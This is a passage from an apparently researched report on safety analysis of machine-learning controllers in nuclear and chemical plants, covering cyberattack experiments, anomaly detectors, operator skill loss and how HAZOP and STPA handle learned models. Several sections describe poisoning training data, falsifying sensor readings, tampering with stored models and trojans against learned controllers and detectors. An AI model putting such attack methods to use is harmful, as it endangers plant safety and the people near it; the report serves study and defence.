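|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | Changing | 0.20 | 5.02 |
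| Tuned automatically | Steady | 0.017 | 3.25 |
| Tuned automatically | Changing | 0.014 | 7.18 |

The automatically tuned forecaster's error grew about 200-fold in steady operation and about 500-fold when power was changing. On its own training records, it grew only about eightfold, from 0.012 to 0.097. A test against the same database would therefore miss most of the increase, as it can with accidental data faults.

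The outputs of the malfunction detector and the steady-running classifier hardly changed, so the system would have treated the plant as healthy while acting on a false forecast. The hand-tuned version forecast too little flow, and Spirito and Lamb reason that a controller would respond by adding water until the steam generator overfilled. The automatic version forecast 210 kilograms a second too much, which could lead a controller to supply too little water and let the steam generator dry out. Either error could also cause an unnecessary reactor shutdown.

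They don't expect a serious accident from this alone. Relief valves and injection systems would compensate, the second steam generator could help, and the most plausible outcome is a shutdown followed by an investigation. To cause a serious accident, an intruder would have to attack the safety systems as well. This is reasonable for a reactor with separate protection, but the experiment didn't test it because nobody attacked the protection. On the invented column, the same argument would hold for high level but not for low level, which has no trip.

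The attack on live readings made a feedwater valve that was 50% open appear to be 30% open. Spirito and Lamb conclude that such false readings could provoke a shutdown. This was an easy test because the researchers had set up the malfunction detector with data that included the same valve at 30%. A false reading that resembled normal operation would have been a harder test. Changing the stored model had a more visible effect. According to Yockey's slides, it raised the share of training data that appeared abnormal from 1.7% to half. Spirito and Lamb consider this attack the least worrying because it takes specialist knowledge and the next retraining tends to erase it.

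The risk ratings are less useful than the measurements. They define "impact" as the change in a model's accuracy, so a high rating doesn't mean serious harm to a reactor. The ratings also changed between May and the final report. In May, Yockey rated tampering with training data as the greatest risk to the automatically tuned system and false live readings as a low-impact one. The final report names false live readings as that system's main high-risk event, even though it describes the automatic forecaster as more susceptible to false training data. *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems* concludes that neither version of the system is inherently more secure. Because the tests covered one steam generator and 18 attacks, "no clear difference" would be safer wording.

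The rest of the final report is mostly conceptual. It discusses trojans, in which someone trains a model to behave normally until a particular pattern appears in its inputs, and adversarial reprogramming, in which manipulated inputs make a model do a job it was not built for, but it tests neither. Spirito and Lamb call the training-data attack a trojan, but it had no trigger and made the forecasts wrong all the time. Their example of reprogramming adds a little random noise to the inputs, as a noisy sensor would.

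The proposed defences include strictly limiting who can log in, monitoring the training database for unexpected changes, encrypting traffic between controllers, and keeping offline copies of the models and their data. Spirito and Lamb add validating any data that engineers will use for retraining. Yockey (2023), in slides from November, also suggests comparing saved model files between training sessions. This is most useful when nobody has retrained the model, because legitimate retraining also changes nearly every parameter. The final report notes that tampering could pass as routine retraining, which is another reason to put each new version through management of change. None of the three documents measures how well any defence works, and Yockey's May slides list that as future work.

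### Spotting a false shutdown at Purdue

The 2025 and 2026 studies found in a short search tested learned detectors more than learned controllers. One of the most informative, *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025), used records from PUR-1, a small research reactor with fully digital controls at Purdue University, to try to detect a deception in which the instruments show a shutdown while the reactor is still at high power.

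Dahm and colleagues' detector is a neural network that forecasts the neutron count, a measure of reactor power, five seconds ahead. They trained it only on normal operation, using data drawn from a 200,000-second data set. It raises an alarm when the difference between its forecast and the reported value, averaged over five seconds or a minute, is too large. To test it, they spliced readings from real shutdowns into records of steady running. In the simplest test they falsified only the neutron count, and in the hardest they falsified five signals, including the positions of all three control rods.

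The detector classified about 93% of seconds correctly in each falsified data set and raised no alarm before the false data began. It detected about 81% of the seconds in which the data were false. Most misses came at the start, when the false readings were still close to the true ones and would not have misled anyone. During normal operation, it wrongly flagged about 0.8% of seconds, or nearly 12 minutes a day for a reactor that runs continuously.

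A second stage checks whether signals that should move together do so. Its results show that false readings are harder to detect when they agree better with each other. When the researchers falsified only the neutron count, it contradicted the separately reported rate of change in every flagged second. When they falsified that rate too, the contradiction disappeared, and the best remaining rule caught about a quarter of the flagged seconds. With five false signals, the share caught rose to 94%, because the reported rod positions changed while another signal, which shows whether each rod is moving, correctly showed no movement. Dahm and colleagues had left that signal alone because operators don't actively monitor it. If they had falsified it too, the records would have resembled a real shutdown, which the detector accepts as normal about 99% of the time. The detector should therefore receive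 at least one relevant measurement by a separate route.

The assumed intruder can alter the signals on the reactor's network but not the physical equipment, and doesn't know that the detector exists. Dahm and colleagues treat a rule broken in two consecutive seconds as proof of falsification and exclude an equipment fault. That seems too confident, since a failing rod-position sensor could break the same rule. They plan to test drifting sensors later. The falsified data sets last only 26 minutes each, and nobody fed false signals to the operators or the reactor during a run.

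### Tests on a sodium loop and water plants

At Argonne National Laboratory, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) tried a wider range of falsifications on data from a test loop that circulates liquid sodium (*AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*). They took 30 days of records from 214 sensors and setpoints, altered copies to simulate 15 scenarios at five levels of severity, and ran four detection methods on each copy, for 300 experiments. They scored the methods by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen falsified sample a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

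A statistical method that looks for abrupt changes had the highest average, 0.785. Two neural networks averaged 0.636 and 0.580, and a method that checks relationships between sensors averaged 0.621. These averages are low partly by design, because the mildest severity level applies only 1% of the full alteration, such as an offset of 0.02 units instead of 2. A plant could tolerate many of the changes that the detectors missed. But the scenario that slowly degraded the precision of readings and added noise was the hardest to detect, averaging 0.592 over all methods and severities, and an operator would also find it hard to notice.

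Blakely and colleagues never fed the altered data back to the sodium loop. In a real attack, the controller would respond to the false reading and change the plant's state. That change might give a detector more evidence, unless the intruder hid it.

*Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) includes that response in a simulation. Its 10,201 runs varied how strongly the attacker pushed the plant away from its target and how inaccurate the attacker's model of the plant was. The altered readings concealed the deviation. CUSUM, a long-established method that adds up small departures from normal, often failed to detect gradual changes promptly. PASAD, which compares new readings with the pattern of past ones, was more sensitive to them. Neither method is a neural network. Because the simulation varies the attacker's knowledge of the plant,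 its assumptions about that knowledge are easier to question than the assumption of a fixed insider.

Many detector studies use the Secure Water Treatment test bed (SWaT) in Singapore, a working plant with six treatment stages. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) puts its output at five gallons of water a minute, roughly the flow of two or three household taps. SWaT's best-known data set covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks, recorded from 51 sensors and actuators, according to *SRLR* (2025). About 12% of the points in the test portion are under attack. Real plants may go years without an attack, so false alarms are likely to outnumber genuine ones even more than they do with drifting sensors.

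*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tested eleven detectors on SWaT with contaminated training data and found that detectors that performed well with clean data were not necessarily robust. A good score on a clean benchmark is therefore weak reassurance for a plant that retrains its detector on recent records, which may be contaminated.

A replica resembles a plant more closely when it includes real control hardware. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes a test bed that, like Yockey's, connects a real industrial controller to the simulated pressurised-water reactor, so researchers can observe actual faults in the controller and its communications. The reactor physics is still simulated. None of these replicas can show whether an intruder would get into a particular plant, or what a tired operator would do when two screens disagree.

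### Which effects are specific to learned models

Most of the damage on the invented column does not depend on machine learning. PID and predictive controllers would act on a false level reading just as they act on a drifted one. Blakely and colleagues note that Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in 2010, caused physical damage through conventional programmable controllers. The theory of such attacks also predates most learned controllers. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) credits Mo and Sinopoli with finding the condition under which false measurements can destabilise a control system and still pass a large set of failure detectors.

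Mo and Sinopoli also proposed a defence called watermarking, which Dahm and colleagues describe. The controller adds small, unpredictable movements to its commands and checks that the measurements respond. On the column, opening the outlet valve by 2 points for ten minutes should lower the level reading by about 1 point if the policy doesn't correct it. A recording of yesterday's level would not show that drop. The added movements make control slightly worse, and the check works only while the intruder can't predict them.

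Learned controllers give attackers two more targets, their training data and their stored parameters. In the Georgia Tech experiment, the forecasts stayed wrong on live data that nobody had altered. Tampering is also harder to recognise in a policy's parameters than in the three constants of a PID controller.

Small false changes to sensor readings may also have large effects. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* warns that neural networks tend to be vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead them. The warning concerns detectors, but a policy is also a neural network, and only tests can show how far a small change in its inputs could move a valve. Published trials more often use natural errors. For example, *deep reinforcement learning based intelligent water level control* (2026) validated a learned tank-level controller on a low-cost microcontroller under disturbances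 and sensor noise. Good results with noise don't rule out a weakness to deliberately chosen errors.

In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a learned policy retunes a PID controller to cope with changing conditions and cyber attacks. Retuning might steady a loop whose readings someone has distorted, but it can't help when the false reading exactly matches the target, because the measured error is then zero and no choice of PID constants reveals the true level.

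A further step is to replace suspect readings with a model's estimates. *iFANnpp* (2024) describes earlier work on the same reactor simulator in which You and colleagues used a neural network to reconstruct the signals and correct for false data. The estimate for one signal depends on the others, so the method needs enough true readings. *iFANnpp* also suggests combining plant data with images and with tracking of people and robots on site, which would give staff evidence that doesn't pass through the plant's transmitters.

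Once staff discover an intrusion, they also have to decide when to trust the controller again. Spirito, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations*, examine a fictional reactor-management system and warn that compromised algorithms could cause a plant-wide loss of confidence, because identifying the affected ones takes significant time. On the invented column, engineers would have to check the network, the stored policy and every record that might enter the next training run. Operators would have to run the column without the policy until the checks were finished, perhaps for weeks.

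## Loss of operator skill, measured in experiments

Operators can run the column without the policy for weeks only if they still have the skill to do it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why automation makes this doubtful, decades before learned controllers reached a plant. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires practice, which operators lose when automation does the daily work.

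### Manual control, diagnosis and noticing

An operator who takes over a process needs to move the valves well, work out what is wrong, and notice in time that something is wrong. Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few moves, while under an inexperienced operator it swings around the target. She argues that an expert who has only watched for a long time may become inexperienced again, mainly in judging how far to move a valve and when.

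Suppose the feed to the invented column has risen by 2 cubic metres an hour and the level has reached 80%. The operator switches off the policy and opens the outlet valve by 20 points, which brings the level down to 50% in 45 minutes. A practised operator then leaves the valve about 7 points beyond its old position, because the extra feed is still arriving. One who has lost this skill returns the valve to its old position, and the level climbs 20 points in the next hour. Bainbridge adds that such an operator can't easily tell whether a problem comes from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudged move.

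To diagnose a problem, operators need an up-to-date picture of the plant and knowledge that people recall easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge notes that operators who control a process by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to build up this picture. The column's alarm sounds 30 minutes before the trip acts, so an operator who hasn't been following the process could spend all of that time catching up.

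A learned policy makes diagnosis even harder. Bainbridge argues that if people must check a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by a method and at a pace that people can follow. Kluge (2016), in *Cognitive Readiness*, similarly argues that operators need to understand predictive control because they accept or reject its results. Operators can at least learn a predictive controller's objective and limits, but they can't read these from a learned policy.

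Operators fail at noticing problems sooner than at their other tasks. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. This limit applies even to a newly trained operator on the first quiet shift, and retraining doesn't remove it. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and the column's alarm uses the same transmitter as the policy.

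### Two weeks without practice

Much of the experimental evidence on process control comes from Annette Kluge, Barbara Frank and their colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum. In their experiments, students learn to start up a simulated waste-water plant by opening valves and switching on heaters in the right order and at the right time. The score is how many litres of purified gas the plant produces within three or four minutes.

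Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, trained 240 engineering students for two hours and analysed the results of the 226 who reached a minimum output. Of the three experiments, one used a fixed order of 13 steps, another made the last steps depend on which of two heater temperatures the plant reached, and another had students run a short second sequence alongside the main one. A week after training, three of the four groups in each experiment had a refresher of about 30 minutes. A week later, everyone started the plant without help.

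For its refresher, the practice group started the plant four times and could use the manual. The test group had one attempt without the manual, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. The rehearsal group did exercises on a computer, such as putting the steps in order, but never ran the plant. The table gives average output in litres at the end of training and at the first attempt two weeks later.

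| Refresher | Fixed order | Order depends on temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 337 → 83 | 396 → 19 | 490 → 44 |
| Practice | 329 → 207 | 378 → 106 | 435 → 294 |
| Single test | 363 → 135 | 407 → 160 | 481 → 159 |
| Rehearsal on a computer | unclear → 113 | 351 → 1 | 469 → 157 |

(The published training output for the first rehearsal group, 150 litres, is below the minimum for inclusion and is probably a misprint.)

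Without a refresher, students lost 75% to 95% of their output in two weeks. These figures overstate the forgetting for two reasons. Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four training runs with a single later run, which would usually be lower even if the student had forgotten nothing. The plant also produces no gas until the student has completed most of the procedure, so one early slip can reduce the score to zero.

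Counting mistakes is fairer. In the fixed-order experiment, students without a refresher made mistakes on 11% of the scored items after training and on 53% two weeks later. In the practice group, the share rose from 20% to 26%. Across all three experiments, practice kept mistakes lower than the single test did, and there was no clear difference between the test and the computer exercises. Frank and Kluge still suggest that the test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time. But they report that the test and practice each took about 30 minutes, and students took the test one at a time while practising in fours, so practice looks like the better choice for a plant with a training simulator.

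A later experiment, *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019), compared 76 students' last training run, rather than their personal best, with their first attempt two weeks later. Output fell 61%, from about 359 litres to 138, among those without a refresher, and 24%, from about 350 to 267, among those who had practised in between.

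By the third attempt the groups no longer differed significantly. The skill comes back quickly, which would help in the weeks after an intrusion, when operators would have time to relearn the column, but would help little when an alarm leaves them 30 minutes before the trip.

The groups also scored about the same on a written test of the procedure. A company that checks its operators with written questions might therefore miss a large loss of skill. This evidence is weakened by the timing of the test, which the students took after five more attempts at the start-up that may have reminded them of what they had forgotten. But *Counteracting skill decay* (2014), an earlier paper by Kluge and Frank, reports two experiments that also support the concern about written questions. Carrying out the procedure as a test preserved the skill better than answering questions about it.

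### From students to operators

Students with two hours' training are a poor stand-in for operators with ten years on a column. Summarising a review of such research, Ruhr University Bochum (2022) lists experience and motivation among the factors that help people retain a complex skill. Operators should therefore lose less skill in a fortnight than the students did. Frank and Kluge caution that experience doesn't fully prevent the loss and that time spent on the task matters more than years in the job. An operator whose column has run automatically for two years has many years in the job but little recent time on the task.

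The nearest test on industrial staff involved only 24 trainee chemical technicians. In *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) used a virtual-reality simulation to refresh the trainees' emergency skills, and the trainees made fewer errors and responded faster. The researchers also note that the chemical industry has no refresher standard comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

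Skill at continuous control seems to last much longer than memory for a sequence of steps. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, trained 25 people extensively on a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Automatic controllers kept oxygen, pressure and three other quantities within range, and the participants took over when something failed, as the operators of the invented column do. The 17 who returned eight months later, without having practiced, did not show the general decline the researchers had expected. The eight who didn't return could have done worse, but the result fits older research Sauer and colleagues review, in which people forgot step-by-step procedures sooner than continuous control.

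This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected the fine judgement of valve movements to decay. Casner and colleagues found similar evidence in a 2014 experiment, in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised it, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. This suggests that an operator of the column might still steady the level after two years but take too long to work out that the transmitter is wrong.

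Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that began to use an AI system that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. They looked only at examinations done without the system, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after.

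The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The endoscopists kept examining patients by hand throughout, so any skill they lost was in spotting growths, which is closer to monitoring a process than to operating valves. The parallel is loose, though, because an endoscopist may see several growths in a day, while an operator may not see a real upset for years.

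None of these studies measured plant operators who work with a learned controller. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, accepts that engineers can test a controller with restricted inputs and outputs for its intended use. But he leaves open whether people who have only monitored will be able to intervene, and asks about a new generation that has never done anything else. Bainbridge had the same worry in 1983, when most of the people monitoring the first automated plants were former manual operators. At Yokkaichi, anyone hired after the controller took over in 2022 may never have routinely adjusted the column's valves by hand.

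### The operator in the risk calculation

The earlier calculation for the invented column assumed that the level climbs dangerously once a year. Suppose a better policy reduces this to 0.1 times a year. The operator still fails to respond 1 time in 10 and the trip fails 1 time in 100:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001\ \text{a year}$$

The worksheet shows one accident in 10,000 years. If the operators lose practice and fail 3 times in 10 instead of once, the frequency triples to one accident in about 3,300 years. The worksheet stays the same, because the alarm, the written response and the trip are all still there.

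The value of 3 in 10 is invented, and none of the experiments measured the real one, because a student forgetting a start-up step is different from an operator failing to answer an alarm. But the direction is plausible, and the better policy contributes to it by making dangerous climbs rarer. If five crews share the shifts and a dangerous climb happens every ten years, each crew handles a real one about once in 50 years.

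| Case | Climbs a year | Operator fails | Trip fails | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, operators in practice | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000 years |
| Better policy, as on the worksheet | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10,000 years |
| Better policy, operators out of practice | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 3,300 years |
| The same, with the trip tested half as often | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 1,700 years |

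Even with operators out of practice, the column is safer than it was under the old policy, so deskilling alone is no reason to reject the better one. But if the company tolerates one accident in 5,000 years, a manager relying on the worksheet's figure of 10,000 might save money by testing the trip half as often, which roughly doubles its chance of failing. The worksheet would then show exactly 5,000 years, but the true figure would be about 1,700.

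Low level is worse because the column has neither an alarm nor a trip for it. If the level also falls dangerously once in 10 years, the bottom of the column runs empty once in 100 years if the operator fails to respond 1 time in 10, and once in 33 years if the operator fails 3 times in 10. Even 1 in 10 is optimistic for an operator who has to notice the fall unaided.

Nuclear risk studies also tend to assign the operator a single failure probability. Shin and Kim (2026) explain in workshop slides that analysts multiply a standard failure probability for a predefined action by factors for the conditions, which gives 0.08 in their example. An analyst could include a factor for lack of practice, but it would describe the operators only at the time of the analysis. Shin and Kim think this method suited operators who controlled equipment directly in predefined accidents better than it suits supervisors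 of automation. A supervisor can also do harm by acting when no action is needed.

On the column, that would mean switching off a working policy. Suppose operators do this twice a year and, being out of practice, start a dangerous climb 1 time in 20. This adds 0.1 climbs a year, as many as the policy itself allows, and the accident frequency doubles again. Such takeovers are plausible, since operators at Yokkaichi phoned wanting to stop a controller that was holding the column steady.

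How often operators need refreshers depends on how their skill fades. Suppose an operator's failure rate rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.3 over two years and a refresher fully restores the skill. With a refresher every six months, the failure rate averages 0.125, and the column has one accident in 8,000 years. If the whole rise instead happens in the first month, as the student experiments might suggest for procedures, the same refreshers would be almost useless, leaving an average failure rate of about 0.28 and one accident in roughly 3,500 years. Two weeks of data on students and eight months on 17 volunteers are too little to show which curve applies in a real control room.

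### Whether relieved operators supervise better

Supporters of automation can answer that an operator who no longer makes routine adjustments has more attention for everything else. Operators at Yokkaichi used to make an adjustment by hand about every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, and each one interrupted whatever else they were doing. Bainbridge partly agrees, writing that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control but may be poor at noticing it in others, so an operator freed from manual control could in principle monitor more variables. She also cites a preliminary study in which operators whose processes were easy to control, by hand or through good automation, had less stress and better health.

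However, making those 96 adjustments also meant that somebody looked at the column 96 times a day. Without them, the half-hour limit on watching applies, and an operator told to look more widely has to watch even more displays where nothing happens.

There is also some evidence that practice at controlling a plant improves supervision of it. In the 2019 experiment, students had to report a tank's level three times while they started the plant. Half of them first went through a mock job interview and counted backwards in seventeens before a panel. Among the other half, those who had practised the week before made all three reports, and those who hadn't made 2.05 on average. The interviewed students averaged 2.42 reports with practice and 1.55 without, although their gas output didn't suffer. A practised procedure probably takes less attention, which leaves more for watching the tank. However,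 Frank and Kluge found that refreshers improved monitoring in two of their experiments but not in the one with two sequences at once.

These results concern supervision during a busy start-up, but the argument for relief is mainly about quiet hours. A direct test would measure how long the same operators take to notice unannounced faults when supervising a plant with and without the learned controller. None of the experiments described here did that. For now, the vigilance research is evidence against the argument, unless the company gives operators something active to do with the time they gain.

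Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could mix good and bad advice at random so that operators have to stay alert. Bainbridge had already warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. She suggested instead that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Either would be a concrete way to meet the requirement by Mascherona and colleagues that operators stay "actively engaged".

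Hand control uses some extra steam and may reduce product quality, but it also supplies the independent valve movements that engineers need to refit the simulator. Simulator practice is safer for the plant, but if operators train on the simulator used to train the policy, any error in it would lead them to make the same mistake as the policy they are supposed to correct.

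## What HAZOP and STPA allow an analyst to include

To trace that shared mistake from the simulator to a flooded column, an analyst would have to examine the simulator, the engineers who fitted it and the people who train operators on it, all of them outside the operating loop. The written rules of HAZOP and STPA determine whether the analyst may or must include them.

### Deviations from a design intent

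*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) states that HAZOP assumes a problem can arise only when something deviates from the design intent. Sensor drift is such a deviation. The level transmitter belongs to the node at the bottom of the column, where the team has to look for causes of high level, and a reading that is too low is one of them. In a control HAZOP, where the signal can be a node of its own, the guide word *less* applied to *level reading* identifies this cause directly. The analysis can also include slow processes. Leveson and Thomas, who count HAZOP among the methods that treat accidents as chains of events, give the example of a tank in which moisture causes corrosion, the corrosion weakens the metal and the tank bursts. But no guide word makes a team ask how far a false reading can drift before anybody notices.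 The team may record only "transmitter fault", with a dead-signal check as the safeguard, which would not detect a drifting signal.

Retraining fits badly into a HAZOP, because a new version of the policy is not more or less of anything in the column. A control HAZOP team could make the installed policy a node and use *other than* to ask what happens if the plant computer runs a version the team never examined. That would cover an engineer loading the wrong file. But if the design intent gives only an average for the level, as the specification in the management-of-change example did, the team would miss the approved version that errs in 40% of start-up cases. To include it, the team would first have to write down how a policy should behave in upsets and during start-up.

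A HAZOP also describes one design on one date. Teams can study an existing plant, but they normally do the study before the plant goes into service. A company may repeat it for a new version of the design under its management-of-change procedure, provided somebody classes the version as a change.

Plant drawings do not show training data, because no pipe or vessel carries them. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues used the example of an underwater robot that recognises objects with a camera. They concluded that a study of the whole system could not naturally include the nodes that would explain why the robot had misclassified an object.

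HAZOP has a different limit with input manipulation, because it records each deviation on a separate line. Suppose one line covers a false level reading and lists comparison with the flows in and out as the safeguard, while another covers a false feed flow reading and lists the level transmitter. Each safeguard is adequate for its own deviation, but an intruder who falsifies both signals at once defeats both, and neither line shows this. A team can consider the two deviations together, but the procedure doesn't prompt it to.

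A HAZOP record lists operators mostly as safeguards, and teams apply guide words to flows and levels, not to safeguards. Teams also judge whether the safeguards suffice, so someone who knew that the operators hadn't run the column by hand for two years could object to the entry. In a control HAZOP, the operator's response can be a node, and the team can list lack of practice as a cause of a *late* response. The analysis still describes the operators as they are on the day of the study.

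### Controllers outside the control room

STPA analysts choose the boundary themselves and can treat anyone who gives commands as a controller. The STPA handbook has chapters on organisational analysis, signs of increasing risk and safety management. In *Hazard Analysis*, a research report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Rebstock (2022) quotes Leveson's view that accidents result from poorly enforced constraints on "the development, design, and operation of the system".

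On the invented column, an analyst could add one box above the policy for the engineers who maintain it. Their command is "release a new version", and their feedback is the plant record. The four categories of unsafe control action then apply without any change:

- The engineers do not release a new version after the feed has changed to a heavier mixture that the old policy handles badly.
- They release a version that leaves the outlet valve still while the level is rising.
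- They release a version trained on records of the sticking valve after a fitter has repaired the valve.
- They end the trial in which operators approve each move before the column has met a large change in feed.

Each entry names a controller, a command and the circumstances, as the handbook requires, and each can have its own loss scenarios. The third might occur because nobody told the engineers about the repair. The requirement would then be for maintenance staff to report valve repairs to whoever trains the policy.

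*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) gives an example of this kind, though for everyday software. The invented application recommends walking trails with a language model, and its control structure includes the data scientists who change the model's version. The paper lists a premature upgrade as an unsafe control action. One cause is that the data scientists trust the improvements in the new version without checking how it works with the rest of the system. Delaying a needed change is also listed as unsafe, and its causes include too much data and poor tools. The paper proposes a modified STPA, but this part of the analysis uses ordinary STPA. The modifications mainly consist of adding more stakeholders, using a language model to write the lists, and inventing safeguards for software that has almost none.

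Analysts can include two of the five hazards without adding a box to the control structure. They have to ask why a controller might receive false feedback, and a drifting transmitter is an obvious answer. They also have to ask why a controller's way of choosing commands might be inadequate. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) draws on the handbook for its list of causes, which includes a control algorithm that "becomes inadequate over time due to changes or degradation". This could happen to the policy if the feed has changed since training, or to the operator through deskilling. The controller in the paper's own analysis is a person who oversees an AI system, and the paper lists dependence on the AI among the relevant factors.

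The table applies these rules to the five hazards. *Covered by rule* means that a team following the method on the usual diagram must ask a question whose answer is the hazard. *Allowed if the analyst draws it* means that the method can include the hazard once somebody adds a node, a cause or a controller. *Hard to express* means that the guide words or categories don't fit the hazard.

| Hazard | HAZOP of the plant | Control HAZOP | STPA |
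|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining and model updates | Hard to express: a new version is not a deviation in any flow or level | Allowed if the analyst draws it: the policy becomes a node, and its intent must describe upsets | Allowed if the analyst draws it: the engineers become a controller that releases versions |
| Faults in the training-data pipeline | Hard to express: no pipe or vessel carries the data | Allowed if the analyst draws it: each step becomes a node, and somebody must state what the data should contain | Allowed if the analyst draws it: the plant record becomes feedback to the engineers |
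| Sensor drift | Covered by rule: a low reading is a cause of high level | Covered by rule: *less* applies to the reading | Covered by rule: the analyst must explain false feedback |
| Input manipulation | Allowed if the analyst draws it: an intruder is one more cause of a false reading | Allowed if the analyst draws it: this works for one signal, but several false signals that agree need a combined line | Allowed if the analyst draws it: false feedback is in the diagram, but the intruder is not |
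| Deskilling | Hard to express: teams do not apply guide words to safeguards | Allowed if the analyst draws it: the operator's response becomes a node | Covered by rule: the operator is a controller whose procedure can become inadequate over time |

These ratings are judgements, and an experienced HAZOP chair could reasonably change some of them. For example, a chair who always examines software versions might call retraining covered. But in eight of the fifteen cells, the method permits the analysis without requiring it. Only three hazards are hard to express, all of them in the plant HAZOP, which was designed for pipes and vessels.

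Analysts may still leave out hazards that HAZOP and STPA allow them to include. Rebstock writes that hazard analyses typically cover the operators, procedures and management context, but may be limited to the equipment that controls the plant. He found plenty of guidance on how to carry out an analysis but little published guidance on how to review one. A reviewer may therefore have no published criterion for sending back a competent STPA that covers only the operating loop. Rebstock also reports the NRC's earlier advice that verifying the constraints is outside the scope of a hazard analysis, so an analyst can require a calibration every eight weeks but someone else has to check that it happens.

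### Adding the development loop

Several research teams have tried to make the development loop a standard part of the analysis, so that including it doesn't depend on whether an analyst thinks of it. HILLS, a 2022 method by Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, applies the HAZOP procedure at three levels: the whole robot, the development of the model, and the model's internal layers. The development level has nodes for data collection, labelling, data cleaning, training settings and installation.

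The guide words need little adjustment. *Less*, for example, means too little data instead of too little water. The researchers add *wrong*, *invalid*, *incomplete*, *perturbed* (for data that an attacker has altered) and *incapable* (for data that nobody can label). One entry in their results is incomplete data cleaning, which leads to incorrect data ranges, and they recommend a consistency check. In another entry, "data poisoning" contaminates the data, and they recommend a detector that checks where the data came from.

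These entries are more specific than "error in learning data", the phrase in Kwon and colleagues' reactor study, but they do not explain what could go wrong in a particular system. The researchers' example, a check of value ranges, would miss the change of units in the invented column's feed-flow tag. The published entries for installation cover only attacks, not what happens when a second version replaces the first. The study covers silent and corrupted sensors but not sensor drift. The human errors at the development level are developers' mistakes, such as a wrong label, and do not include the robot's users losing skill.

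Qi and colleagues' 2023 survey, which found that 29 of 31 papers model only operation, also introduces DeepSTPA, a method based on STPA. They apply it to an automatic emergency brake whose controller learned by trial in a simulator. Their baseline is an earlier STPA by other researchers, with a diagram of sensors, a controller and actuators. An analyst can use that diagram to find that the controller fails to give the correct braking signal, but not to examine how it learned to brake.

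DeepSTPA adds a developer to the baseline diagram. The developer prepares the simulated environment, designs the reward (the score that training tries to raise), chooses the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training starts), and tests the result. Qi and colleagues can therefore include two unsafe control actions that the baseline diagram cannot, "incomplete reward function design" and "wrong hyperparameter setting". In the first, a developer forgets a secondary goal, so the trained brake performs poorly and the car may hit something.

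The column has the same omission. The policy's training score includes no extra deduction for liquid on the trays, so training might favour a policy that holds the level very steady all year but floods the column once. An analyst who includes the developer in the diagram can require the developer to deduct heavily for every minute above 75%. If the diagram shows only the operating loop, the analyst can still require that the level stay below 75%, but has nobody in the diagram to assign that requirement to.

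The rest of the DeepSTPA analysis is less convincing. The two entries don't describe the circumstances in which the developer's action is unsafe, although the handbook calls for them. DeepSTPA also divides the neural network into layers and looks for unsafe actions inside it, such as a layer that extracts too little information from its input. The resulting requirements include more varied training data, a balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, and reuse of past experience. These would apply to almost any project of this kind, and a reviewer could not tell from them how much variety or reuse was enough.

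The comparison with the baseline is weak evidence that DeepSTPA works better. Qi and colleagues rated both methods themselves, judging that ordinary STPA found hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", but they didn't count the hazards. The learned brake and the baseline also came from different papers, and the baseline's analysts considered only hardware and software causes. Part of the difference may therefore come from studying a different brake. The central point doesn't depend on the ratings, because an analyst can't find a developer's mistake in a diagram that leaves out developers.

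DeepSTPA could handle retraining, because its diagram has arrows from operation back to development, and Qi and colleagues describe development as a spiral in which new operating data lead to new models. But their published example covers only one cycle and ends with the first trained braking model.

### Testing the policy in place of reading it

An analyst can't read a learned policy to find out why it would choose an unsafe command, so RL-STPA, a 2026 method from Senczyszyn and colleagues, uses experiments. Analysts divide the task into phases, test the trained policy separately in each one, and then repeat the tests with disturbances.

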